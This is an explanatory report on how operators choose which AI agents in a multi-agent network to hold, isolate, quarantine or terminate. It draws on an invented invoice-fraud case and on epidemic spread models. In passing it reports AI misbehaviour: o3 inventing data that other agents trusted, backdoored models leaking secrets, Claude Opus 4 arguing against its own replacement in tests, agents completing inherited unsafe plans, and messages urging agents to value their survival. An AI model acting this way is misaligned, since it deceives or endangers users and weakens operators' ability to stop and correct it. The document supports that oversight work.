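# Which AI agents may be shut down or isolated in a multi-agent system

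## Agents, networks and the ways to stop one

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it use tools, accounts and other software to pursue a task. Agents that exchange messages, share data or hand tasks to one another make up a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed them to work together. When something goes wrong, the operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and controls its permissions) has to decide which agents to stop, and how completely. Many agents can be involved. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a paper on containing faults among agents, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part.

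### How agents work together

A model produces text, which the program around it turns into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program then returns the results to the model, so the agent runs in a loop of planning a step, taking it, observing the outcome and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. It also counts each running copy of a design as a separate agent with its own context. An operator can therefore stop one copy and leave fifty others running with the same flaw.

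Agents can connect through delegation. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, and a sub-agent is one that another agent has started to do part of its task. Some systems start sub-agents without a human asking for them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries. Agents also send each other messages, in free text or a fixed format. They can share memory without exchanging messages, when one agent writes to a document or database that another reads later.

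Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a company hiring an employee. A personnel agent processes the hire, IT agents set up access and finance agents set up pay. When the same group consulted companies for the 2026 study, they found that few had deliberately linked agents in this way, except in coding tools whose agents delegate parts of a job. But agents that work for different people in a company can still interact through a shared calendar or codebase, so an operator may be running a multi-agent system without intending to.

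### How a fault spreads

In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, a sub-agent's permissions cannot exceed those of the agent that started it. Data, however, can pass between branches. If an agent in one branch writes false data to a file and an agent in another branch reads it, the second agent can act on that data with a tool it is allowed to use, and a permission check at each step would pass.

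The researchers measured this in a three-agent smart-home service they built. A planner issued the device schedule once, at the start. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on request, keeping its memory between requests. An automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers corrupted one schedule entry and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks had used the bad data and the assistant had sent 7 wrong lamp commands. With no intervention, it sent another 13, and it stayed within its permissions throughout.

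An agent, task or output is called tainted if it has used faulty or malicious data from another. Under the paper's definition, a task is tainted if it is the origin of the bad data, or if it used something after that thing became tainted. A task that read a file before the file was corrupted is therefore clean. Taint spreads only through data and shared memory, so an orchestrator does not become tainted merely by starting a sub-agent that later becomes tainted. Tracing taint requires a provenance record, which is a log of which agent produced each piece of data and which agents later used it.

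Shared files can spread one agent's error to many others. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, models from several companies have their own computers and share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

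In another route, which security engineers call the confused deputy, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. People can exploit the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches. An insider tells it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, although the insider had no authority to have the logs deleted. In cases like these, investigators looking for an agent that exceeded its permissions would probably find none.

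### Six ways to stop an agent

"Stopping" an agent can mean anything from pausing one message to taking a model out of service. The table lists these measures from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Pauses one task, message or action, reversibly | The agent's other tasks, and every other agent |
| Revocation | Withdraws a permission or credential | The agent itself, with any tools and accounts it still has |
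| Isolation | Cuts the agent's connections to other agents or to outside systems | The agent's own processing, and any agent that has already used its output |
| Quarantine | Isolates the agent and preserves its memory and records, pending examination and a decision | The rest of the network, tainted agents included; the agent too, unless the operator also pauses it |
| Termination | Ends the agent's run, with or without deleting its state | Possibly its sub-agents, and any credentials that nobody has cancelled |
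| Withdrawal of the model | Takes a model version out of service for every agent that uses it | Agents on other models, and whatever data the stopped agents left behind |

A more severe measure does not necessarily prevent more harm. In the smart-home test, Zhan and colleagues cut the planner's outgoing connections after the late alarm, but an average of 11 wrong lamp commands still went out, compared with 13 with no intervention, because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Revoking only the assistant's access to the lamp prevented all of the wrong commands, but the assistant kept answering users from the corrupted schedule, giving about 33 tainted answers per run. Quarantining everything tainted stopped both the commands and the answers, so users got no replies at all, while the automation agent kept working as before. These are the designers' own tests, on faults they planted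 themselves, but they show that a measure's effect depends heavily on where in the network it is applied.

Shutting down an agent does not always stop its sub-agents or remove its access. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after the operator has ended the orchestrator that started them. Their remedies include a shutdown signal that each agent passes to its sub-agents, and a time limit after which an agent's run ends automatically. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists "lingering access" among the risks of failing to decommission agents securely.

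Withdrawing a model is the broadest and least precise measure, since a single version may be running thousands of agents that have nothing to do with the incident. In a small-scale example, the operator of the AI Village banned o3 after it had spread invented information for months. The ban applied only to that platform.

### Three tests for choosing which agents to stop

Under the status test, an operator may stop an agent because of its identity, owner, model version or registration. The operator has to establish that the agent belongs to the class in question, but does not have to prove anything about what it did in the incident.

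Under the role test, an operator may stop an agent because of its position in the network, regardless of what the agent has done. For example, the operator may stop an agent that directs the other agents or one that every payment passes through.

The contribution test is narrower in time because it allows an operator to stop an agent only while the agent's actions are helping to cause the harm.

None of the tests fixes the measure. An operator could apply any of them and then choose a ten-minute hold or a termination.

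### The invoice network

Suppose that a furniture maker pays its suppliers through a network of six agents, five of them its own.

- The orchestrator receives the instruction to pay the day's invoices, divides the work and starts the invoice reader, the records agent and the payments agent as its sub-agents.
- The invoice reader opens incoming invoices, extracts the amounts and bank details, and stores them in a shared supplier file.
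- The records agent keeps that file in order and checks each invoice against it.
- The payments agent is the only one with access to the company's bank account.
- The monitor reads the logs of the other company agents and alerts a member of staff when something looks wrong. It cannot stop a payment.
- The outside agent belongs to a timber supplier, which runs it on its own systems. It sends invoices and answers queries about them.

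One afternoon the outside agent sends an invoice for €48,000. The company received the timber and owes the money, but the bank details on the invoice are for a stranger's account. Nobody at the company knows why. An attacker may have taken over the outside agent, or it may have picked up a wrong number from the supplier's systems. The invoice reader stores the new details in the supplier file. The records agent then compares the invoice with the file and reports a match, since the file now holds the details from the invoice. The orchestrator adds the invoice to the afternoon's batch, along with 30 correct ones. Ten minutes before the payments agent is due to pay, the monitor flags the change of account, although none of the company's agents has exceeded its permissions.

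Once the money has gone, the company cannot recover it alone. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk whenever an agent's action binds two organisations, because undoing the action takes cooperation, a contract dispute or legal action, all of which happen at human speed.

The case is invented but plausible. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a limited scope, produce a faulty outcome in a task such as approving payments, and the logs are too fragmented to show which one caused the error. The supplier's agent is more speculative. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but Reid and colleagues report that humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

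Suppose the member of staff who receives the alert has one instruction, "stop the bad agent". The outside agent supplied the false details, but it has already sent them, so cutting it off would not stop the payment. Nor could the company terminate it, since it runs on the supplier's systems (who may lawfully do so is a separate matter). The invoice reader let the details in and has finished its part in this payment, but it would store the next false number in the same way. The records agent has confirmed the false details and will confirm them again for the next invoice. The payments agent has made no error of its own, but its next action will lose the money.

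Terminating the orchestrator might stop the three agents below it, but if no shutdown signal reaches them, the payments agent might continue working through its batch. Withdrawing the invoice reader's model version would also stop the monitor if it uses the same version, even though hardly anyone would call the monitor bad.

Better logs would help trace an outcome to one agent, but only up to a point. Reid and colleagues distinguish several reasons why investigators fail to do this. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but the decisive step is still hard to identify. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In those cases, Reid and colleagues think the outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together. The invoice case fits this description only partly, because the false details have a clear origin,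 but the payment then still depended on four company agents doing their ordinary work. Stopping all five of the company's agents in time would keep the €48,000 in the account, but it would also hold up 30 correct payments and switch off the monitor that raised the alarm.

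## The case for judging by status

Under the status test, an operator decides which agents to stop by looking up facts about them instead of working out who caused the harm. The operator can use several kinds of facts.

| Kind of status | What the operator checks | A rule the furniture maker could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the agent can prove that it is the agent it claims to be | Refuse messages from any agent that cannot |
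| Registration | Whether a trusted register has a current entry for the agent | Refuse agents whose registration has lapsed |
| Owner | Which person or company answers for the agent | Cut off every agent that belongs to a particular supplier |
| Model version | Which model the agent runs on | Pause every agent on a version with a known fault |
| Membership of a compromised group | Whether the agent shares a stolen key, an infected tool or a hacked server with other agents | Quarantine every agent that uses the infected tool |

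Some of these facts are better evidence of danger than others. It is reasonable to suspect an agent that shares an infected tool with a hacked agent, but an expired registration may only mean that someone forgot to renew it.

### How an operator can enforce a status rule

Any agent can claim any name, so a status rule needs identifiers that an impostor cannot forge. Usually, the agent signs its messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys. If fifty agents share one key, withdrawing it cuts off all fifty, and nobody can tell which agent used it. Many developers give an agent only an API key, a fixed string that lets software use a service. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that such a key does not prove identity, because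 anyone who obtains it can use it.

An identifier can also include the facts that a status rule depends on. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an agent ID that records who created, owns and controls the agent, along with its software version and a hash of its model. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model.

Registration then links the identifier to someone who answers for the agent. In *SAGA* (2025), a security design for networks of agents, users register each agent with a provider, which ties the agent to the user and to one of the user's devices. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a proposed directory of agents, gives each agent a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to that agent. The agent has to renew the certificate before it expires, and the directory can revoke it early, for example if the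 key is stolen.

The check can be very short. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) includes code for a registry in which an agent passes if its credential is active, has not expired and comes from an authorised issuer. Separate functions let an issuer suspend or revoke a credential, so one registry can support both temporary and permanent stops.

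Revoking a credential works only if the tools and agents on the other side check it and refuse agents that fail. An operator can force every tool inside one company to check, but this is much harder between companies. Reid and colleagues report that agents have no widely trusted issuer of credentials, and no reliable way exists to tell everyone who might accept a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but suit long-running agents poorly. A security specialist in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommends time-limited credentials to keep agents from operating indefinitely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying agents, notes that the public registry needed to check credentials and trace owners does not yet exist. For now, an operator can enforce a status rule mainly on its own network.

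### Why status is attractive

An operator can check status before anything has gone wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to deny access to any agent or key missing from their trusted registry, and to require fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. Software can run these checks as fast as the agents work, and would block an unregistered agent before it could send a false invoice. The agent's owner has to show that the agent is in good standing.

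The operator also doesn't have to work out which agent caused what. In the invoice case, the staff member would have ten minutes to trace the error through four company agents. Looking up which model each agent runs on takes seconds if the company keeps a good register.

Judging by status may also be fairer. An operator who judges every incident on its facts may go easy on its own agents, or on those of an important customer. A rule that stops every agent on a faulty version leaves less room for favouritism, and owners can find out beforehand what would get their agents stopped. How fair such a rule is depends on whether the agents it groups together are alike in a relevant way, which is easier to defend when they share a fault than when they share an owner.

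The strongest argument is that copies of one model may share one flaw. All agents on a model version have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so a message that tricks one may well trick the others. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Boisvert and colleagues on backdoors, hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger later. Boisvert's team planted them by poisoning a small fraction of the examples used for fine-tuning, a late stage of training. The backdoors survived further training and made the model leak confidential information with over 80% success. Every organisation that builds an agent on such a model gets the backdoor. An operator who waits for each agent to misbehave before acting could therefore see the same failure many times.

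Different models can also share flaws. In another study cited by Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This supports the general worry about shared mistakes, but the study compared different models. An operator who stops one version may therefore leave another running with a similar weakness.

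### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a precedent for stopping a whole class before anyone has shown that each member is faulty. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737-8 crashed about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the entire 737 MAX series.

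The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), identified no fault in any of the grounded aircraft. It cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking, which showed similarities between the two crashes and raised "the possibility of a shared cause". Both crashed aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9, noting that the two models had nearly identical design features.

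The order let aircraft already in the air complete their flights, and operators could apply for permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a court to review it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) ended the grounding but required corrective action on the aircraft and new training for pilots. The FAA had grounded the aircraft as a class but released them partly one by one. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, there were four design changes for the type, and each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a readiness flight before it returned to service.

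The grounding followed two crashes and some evidence of a link between them, so it was not based on status alone. Regulators also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. Miller and Gillies (2019) reported for the Associated Press that about 40 countries had barred the aircraft before Canada and the United States did. Until then, the FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe.

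The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. Aircraft of one type have nearly the same parts and do nearly the same job, but two agents running on the same model can have different instructions, tools and memories. A flaw that would be disastrous in a payments agent may do no harm in an agent that summarises weather reports. A model version together with the tools it can use might be a closer equivalent of an aircraft type.

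### Harmless agents inside the class, harmful agents outside it

One objection is that a status rule stops agents that have done nothing wrong and never would have. The rule can also cover far more than its target when the operator cannot tell who or what has the relevant status. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort its users by nationality.

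Defenders can reply that the objection assumes knowledge the operator does not have. When the FAA issued its order, nobody knew which aircraft were safe. An operator in the same position can stop every agent in the class first, then release them as evidence comes in, perhaps starting with those that have no access to money. The status test also does not require termination, and holding a harmless agent for an hour may do very little damage.

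This is a good defence of a short stop that can be lifted. Airlines could get a stop lifted through tests and a right of review, but there is not yet a standard way to do this for agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open research questions when an agent's certificate should become invalid and what recourse there should be if it contains mistakes.

A more serious objection is that a status rule misses registered agents that do harm within valid permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent's identity is genuine, the logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.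 The agent would also pass the registry check described earlier, which covers whether its credential is active, in date and properly issued, but not what the agent is doing.

Owners who want to cause harm can also get new identities. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If registration is easy, an owner whose agent loses its credential can register another agent.

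Defenders would answer that an agent's status can change. As soon as the company learns about the infected tool, it can treat every agent that uses the tool as compromised and cut them all off at once. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves unusually. Reid and colleagues suggest countering disposable identities by tying each agent to a verified human, which would let others see that several agents have the same owner. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, reports a similar proposal to give every identity an "owner of record".

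Knowing who owns an agent would make bans harder to evade, but it depends on registries that mostly do not exist. Trust scores and lists of compromised agents require somebody to notice the strange behaviour or find the infected tool first. The operator then has to look into conduct anyway, and loses some of the speed that made judging by status attractive.

### Status in the invoice network

For the furniture maker, much depends on when it checks the outside agent's status. If it checks when the invoice arrives and finds that the agent's registration has lapsed, or that another customer has already reported that the supplier's system was hacked, it can refuse the invoice and keep the false details out of the supplier file.

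Otherwise the agent passes, even if an attacker has taken it over along with its keys, because the signature on the invoice would still be valid. It would also pass if it had picked up a wrong number from the supplier's systems. The company could refuse every agent it does not own, but this would also block the supplier's correct invoices.

The status test is less useful when the monitor raises the alarm ten minutes before the payment. It would be too late to cut off the outside agent, which is the obvious target because it belongs to someone else. The payments agent, which is about to send the money, has a genuine identity, a current registration and a trusted owner. A rule against the invoice reader's model version would stop the payments agent only if the two shared that version.

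The company could instead treat every agent that relies on the supplier file as part of a compromised group. That would stop the payments agent in time, but it would also delay 30 correct payments. But to apply this rule, the staff member would have to know that the false details were in the file and which agents used it, so the company would already be tracing how the error spread.

### Moral status as a reason for restraint

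Status can also be a reason to protect an agent. Some philosophers and AI companies think certain AI systems may have interests of their own, which would give them moral status, meaning they would matter morally for their own sake.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what US law should do if a future AI system qualified as a person. Their possible criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, sentience and the ability to keep promises, and they judge that current language models do not qualify. A system that did qualify would plausibly have a right to continued existence. Permanent deletion would infringe that right, but a suspension that saved the system's weights and state would not, because the system could later resume. Suspension would still restrict the system's liberty, as quarantine and pre-trial detention restrict a human's, but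 the law permits such restrictions for public safety if the authorities follow a fair procedure.

On this view, an operator could still hold, isolate or quarantine a dangerous agent. The operator would have to review whether the stop was still necessary, and would need a much stronger justification for deleting the agent's state. Moral status would therefore affect what the operator may do to an agent more than which agent it may act against. In practice, this may differ little from ordinary security work, since investigators usually want to keep the agent's memory as evidence.

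Anthropic has adopted some precautions of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models when it retires them. It described risks to the models' welfare as the most speculative of its reasons. Another reason was safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company wrote that it remained uncertain about the moral status of its models.

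Preserving a model's weights does not preserve an individual agent, because every agent on the model shares those weights and each agent's record of its own work is in its context and files. Wiping that record would be compatible with Anthropic's promise but not with the suspension that Alexander and Simon describe. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a reason to keep such records that does not depend on whether the agent feels anything. An AI companion's personality is partly in its chat history, and deleting that history could harm people who treat the companion as part of their family or community. Few people are likely to treat a payments agent this way.

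It is also unclear what would have moral status. Alexander and Simon point out that one language model has billions of short-lived, overlapping instances. If only the model matters, terminating one agent destroys nothing of moral importance. If every instance matters, an orchestrator that discards its sub-agents after each task is deleting beings with interests even when there has been no incident.

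Several prominent figures oppose rights for AI because they fear such rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. Alexander and Simon distinguish suspension, which can be reversed, from deletion, and this answers much of the concern. They also claim that suspension would be permissible in almost every situation that matters for safety, and might be enough. This claim is harder to establish, since a system might resist suspension or have copies elsewhere.

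Other sceptics question the evidence that AI systems have interests at all. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the retirement of Opus 3 under the headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a system's persuasive statements about itself should count for less when its training could explain them, although it calls for more precautions if independent evidence of consciousness supports them. Anthropic accepts that the context of a retirement interview can bias the model's answers.

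An agent that objects to being shut down may also have picked up the objection from another agent in the network. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among agents, includes a test message telling agents that they have a stake in their own survival and that arbitrary deletion harms them. An operator who spared every agent that objected would give attackers a reason to spread such messages.

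*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that operators should pay attention to welfare-like states even if the question of moral status stays open, because such states can affect what a model does. It claims that repeated rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, which predicts behaviour relevant to safety. If so, how an operator stops agents could affect how safely they behave afterwards, even if they feel nothing.

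## The case for judging by role

The case for judging agents by role is that a fault can do more harm in some positions in a network than in others. An agent in an important position can pass a fault to many others or turn it into an action that nobody can undo. Stopping that one agent may therefore prevent more harm than stopping several of its neighbours, even if it has done nothing wrong.

### Which positions matter

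Orchestrators are the obvious candidates, because other agents build on their plans. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

An agent that gives no orders can have similar influence if many others read what it writes. In the AI Village, one empty file kept four agents searching for four days.

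Agents with powerful credentials also matter, because a false plan does no damage outside the network until an agent with access to a bank account or a factory machine acts on it.

Many attacks arrive through gateways, the agents that read material from outside. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading Moltbook. Reid and colleagues, who report the count, suggest first passing such material through an agent that has no permission to act.

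An operator can list these positions before anything goes wrong. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source group in the finance industry, recommends classifying agents by their privileges and the sensitivity of their data, and keeping a table of which types may communicate. The operator can also test how the system handles losing an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend making sub-agents unavailable and measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. Doing the same with the orchestrator would show what the other agents do without it.

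The role test also covers agents that a status check would miss. If a registered agent with valid permissions controls the company's money, the operator can stop it for that reason alone, without proving that an attacker has taken it over.

### The mathematics of spread

Epidemiologists have a standard model for infections that people can catch repeatedly, and computer scientists use it for worms and other faults. Applied to agents, it treats each one as either infected or healthy. An infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. In a finite network the outbreak always ends eventually, so the practical question is how soon. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved that it ends quickly if

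β/δ < 1/λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. "Quickly" means that the expected length of the outbreak grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents.

The adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every agent. It has a 1 where two agents share a link and a 0 everywhere else. If every agent has a score, we can replace each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores. For certain sets of scores, this step multiplies every score by the same number. The largest such number is the eigenvalue λ₁, and it indicates how fast something can multiply as it passes along the links. While few agents are infected, the outbreak grows at a rate of at most βλ₁ − δ, so it shrinks if recovery (δ) outpaces transmission (βλ₁).

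In a star-shaped network, one orchestrator is connected to 19 workers that communicate only through it. If the orchestrator starts with a score of √19 and each worker with a score of 1, then after one step the orchestrator has 19 and each worker has √19. Every score has been multiplied by √19, so the largest eigenvalue is √19, or about 4.36, and the threshold is 1/4.36, or about 0.23.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Threshold for β/δ |
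|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator and 19 workers | 4.36 | 0.23 |
| The same, with five workers removed | 3.74 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only the orchestrator removed | 0 | None, as no links remain |
| One orchestrator, 19 workers and a file that all the workers share | 6.16 | 0.16 |
| The same, with the orchestrator removed | 4.36 | 0.23 |

Suppose an infected agent takes an hour on average to recover and infects each neighbour about once every four hours. The ratio is then 0.25, which is above the threshold for the full star but below it once five workers are removed. If the infection spreads twice as fast, the ratio is 0.5, and the operator would have to remove 16 of the 19 workers to get below the threshold. Removing the orchestrator stops the spread at any ratio.

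The last two rows of the table show how much this depends on the orchestrator being the only connection between the workers. In those rows, the shared file counts as one more agent that can catch the infection, pass it on and recover. Removing the orchestrator then raises the threshold only from 0.16 to 0.23, because the workers can still infect one another through the file.

In a star network, it is obvious which agent to remove. For more complex networks, *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius to Control Epidemic Spread*, by Saha, Adiga and colleagues, presents algorithms that search for a small set of removals that lowers the largest eigenvalue.

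The formula gives a cautious threshold, because an outbreak in the model is certain to end quickly below it but may also end quickly above it. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, simulated star networks of many sizes and found that the real threshold was about 1.5 times the formula's value. For 19 workers that would be about 0.34.

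The model also rests on strong assumptions, set out in Van Mieghem's *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014). It assumes a fixed network with two-way links, one transmission rate for all links, one recovery rate for all agents, and independent infections and recoveries. Real networks of agents break most of these assumptions, since orchestrators start new sub-agents during a task and copies of one model may fail together. Some are easy to relax. Van Mieghem shows that the formula also gives a safe limit for one-way links, and *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a version for agents that recover at different rates.

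The assumption that agents can catch the same fault again matters more. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* finds that a star has no sharp threshold if each agent becomes immune once it recovers. An outbreak that begins among the workers then ends soon, and its expected size stays in proportion to the number of workers infected at the start. *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars* (2026) finds that a threshold returns when immunity is temporary and several stars are connected, as they might be in a network with several orchestrators. The mathematical case for removing an orchestrator is therefore stronger when agents keep catching the same fault, for example because they reread a corrupted file, than when a repair is permanent.

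### An epidemic of unsafe plans

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent apply epidemic models to AI agents. They describe three processes. In accidental mutation, an agent on a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe plan by itself. In contagion, another agent receives the plan and adopts it. In recovery, an affected agent drops the plan, although the formal model also counts agents as recovered if an operator has quarantined or reset them. The plan travels in messages, files and the agents' working context, so the AI models' weights stay the same.

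In the simplest version of the model, the number of agents that one affected agent affects is the number of handoffs it makes before recovering, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. Three handoffs and a 40% chance give 1.2, and any number above 1 can lead to a large outbreak. Stopping an agent that hands work to many others lowers this number, but making mutations rarer does not.

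To measure how readily models adopt an unsafe plan, the researchers built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated tasks in areas such as software releases, medical email and accounts payable. Each task has two tools for inspecting the situation, one that takes a prohibited action and one that resolves the matter safely. A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals produced histories of an agent working towards the prohibited action. The researchers cut off each history after the agent requested the action but before it received a result. They then gave the history to another model, presented as its own earlier work, and told it to continue. For comparison, they gave the model a legitimate task in one condition and a direct request for the prohibited action in another.

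The four models in the main test did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks where they inherited unsafe work. Much of that gap is unsurprising because the inherited histories included a harmful request, so direct requests are a better comparison. The model deepseek-v4-flash carried out the prohibited action in 40% of tasks when asked directly and 85% when it inherited the work. Across the four models, the rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher with inherited work than with direct requests.

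This gives the role test some support, since orchestrators spend much of their time handing work to others. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each task once per model in each condition, and even a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could have a true rate of harm of almost 14%. They did not measure how often agents produce unsafe plans in ordinary use. They tested a single handoff, so they have not shown that a plan can spread from agent to agent by itself. They also do not know whether agents would respond to real messages as they did to these artificial histories.

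In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave two of the models only the first part of each history. One model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the other 38. The other model did no harm in any case. If unfinished actions account for much of the danger, an operator might remove them from handoffs and leave the orchestrator running.

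### Stopping an agent that has done nothing

The role test allows an operator to stop an agent that has made no mistake. Its defenders can accept this because stopping an agent need not imply blame. Firefighters cut the power to a burning building even when they don't suspect the wiring caused the fire. Similarly, an orchestrator has no claim to keep running, at least if it has no interests of its own. The operator can also restart it later.

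But this defence works only if the harm depends on the agent's position. In the smart-home test, cutting off the planner helped little because the assistant already had the false schedule. Likewise, removing the hub of a star network ends transmission, but workers already infected can keep doing harm until they recover.

Operators may also be wrong about how their agents connect. Wu and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, by default placed supposedly separate runs on one shared network. They passed three test messages from one run to another. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the test does not show that agents would find this route. But a plan of the network that omitted it would be incomplete, and an operator who stopped the orchestrator relying on that plan might leave a route through which the fault could still spread.

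### Sub-agents left running

Removing the orchestrator leaves 19 isolated points in the mathematical model, but in a real network it may leave 19 running agents that still have their tools and tasks. Some might wait for a reply, while others would continue with their last instruction or start sub-agents.

Reid and colleagues trace this failure to gaps in how operators keep track of agents and end their runs. If an operator relies on the orchestrator to pass on a shutdown signal, the signal may never go out, because the orchestrator is the agent the operator has decided to stop and it may have crashed or be under an attacker's control. A time limit on each sub-agent avoids this problem, although a sub-agent with access to money could do a lot of damage before the limit expires. Reid and colleagues also suggest caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use. They add that withdrawing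 a permission has to interrupt work already under way, because an agent that checks its permissions only at the start of a task will carry on.

It might be safer to pause the sub-agents first, through the platform that runs them, and then stop the orchestrator. This still uses position to decide which agents to stop, but it affects twenty agents rather than the one it first seemed to affect. Much of the role test's appeal was that the operator could act on a single agent and leave the others working.

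### Should some roles be exempt?

Some agents do work that is dangerous to interrupt. The operator may lose sight of the rest of the incident if it switches off the monitor. Suppose the furniture maker also has an agent that controls a timber-drying kiln and has to lower the heat in stages. A rule that stopped every agent that controls equipment could leave the kiln hot and cause a second accident.

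Exempting these roles from any stop would give attackers an obvious target. Checking an exempt agent's identity would not be enough because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a recognised sender may itself carry an unsafe plan. A compromised monitor could stay silent during an attack or raise false alarms. If the company stopped the orchestrator at every alarm, an attacker could use the monitor to shut down the whole network.

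It makes more sense to protect the function than the agent. The kiln has to be cooled, but a conventional control program or a member of staff may be able to do it. FINOS recommends arranging such fallbacks in case an important agent becomes unavailable. If a fallback is ready, the operator can stop the kiln agent immediately. Otherwise, the operator could revoke the agent's other permissions, let it finish cooling the kiln under supervision and then quarantine it. If an attacker is already using the agent to overheat the kiln, the reason for the exemption no longer applies, and the operator should cut the agent's access at once and send someone to the kiln.

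For monitors, Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the logs and the power to intervene outside the control of the agents being monitored. The monitor needs a similar check, so a person or a separate system should be able to stop it and read the original logs. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator may make the same errors as the system it evaluates, so it would also help to run the monitor on a different model from the agents.

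A monitor's permissions affect how much harm it could do. If it only reads logs and alerts a human, it has no link for infecting other agents, and in a model with one-way links it adds nothing to the largest eigenvalue. A monitor that can also stop agents would be more useful in a fast-moving incident, but an attacker who took it over could stop them too.

### Role in the invoice network

Four of the furniture maker's five agents hold important positions, and there is an argument for exempting the fifth, the monitor. In a network this small, a rule to stop the important agents would stop nearly all of them, so the company has to decide which position matters for this harm.

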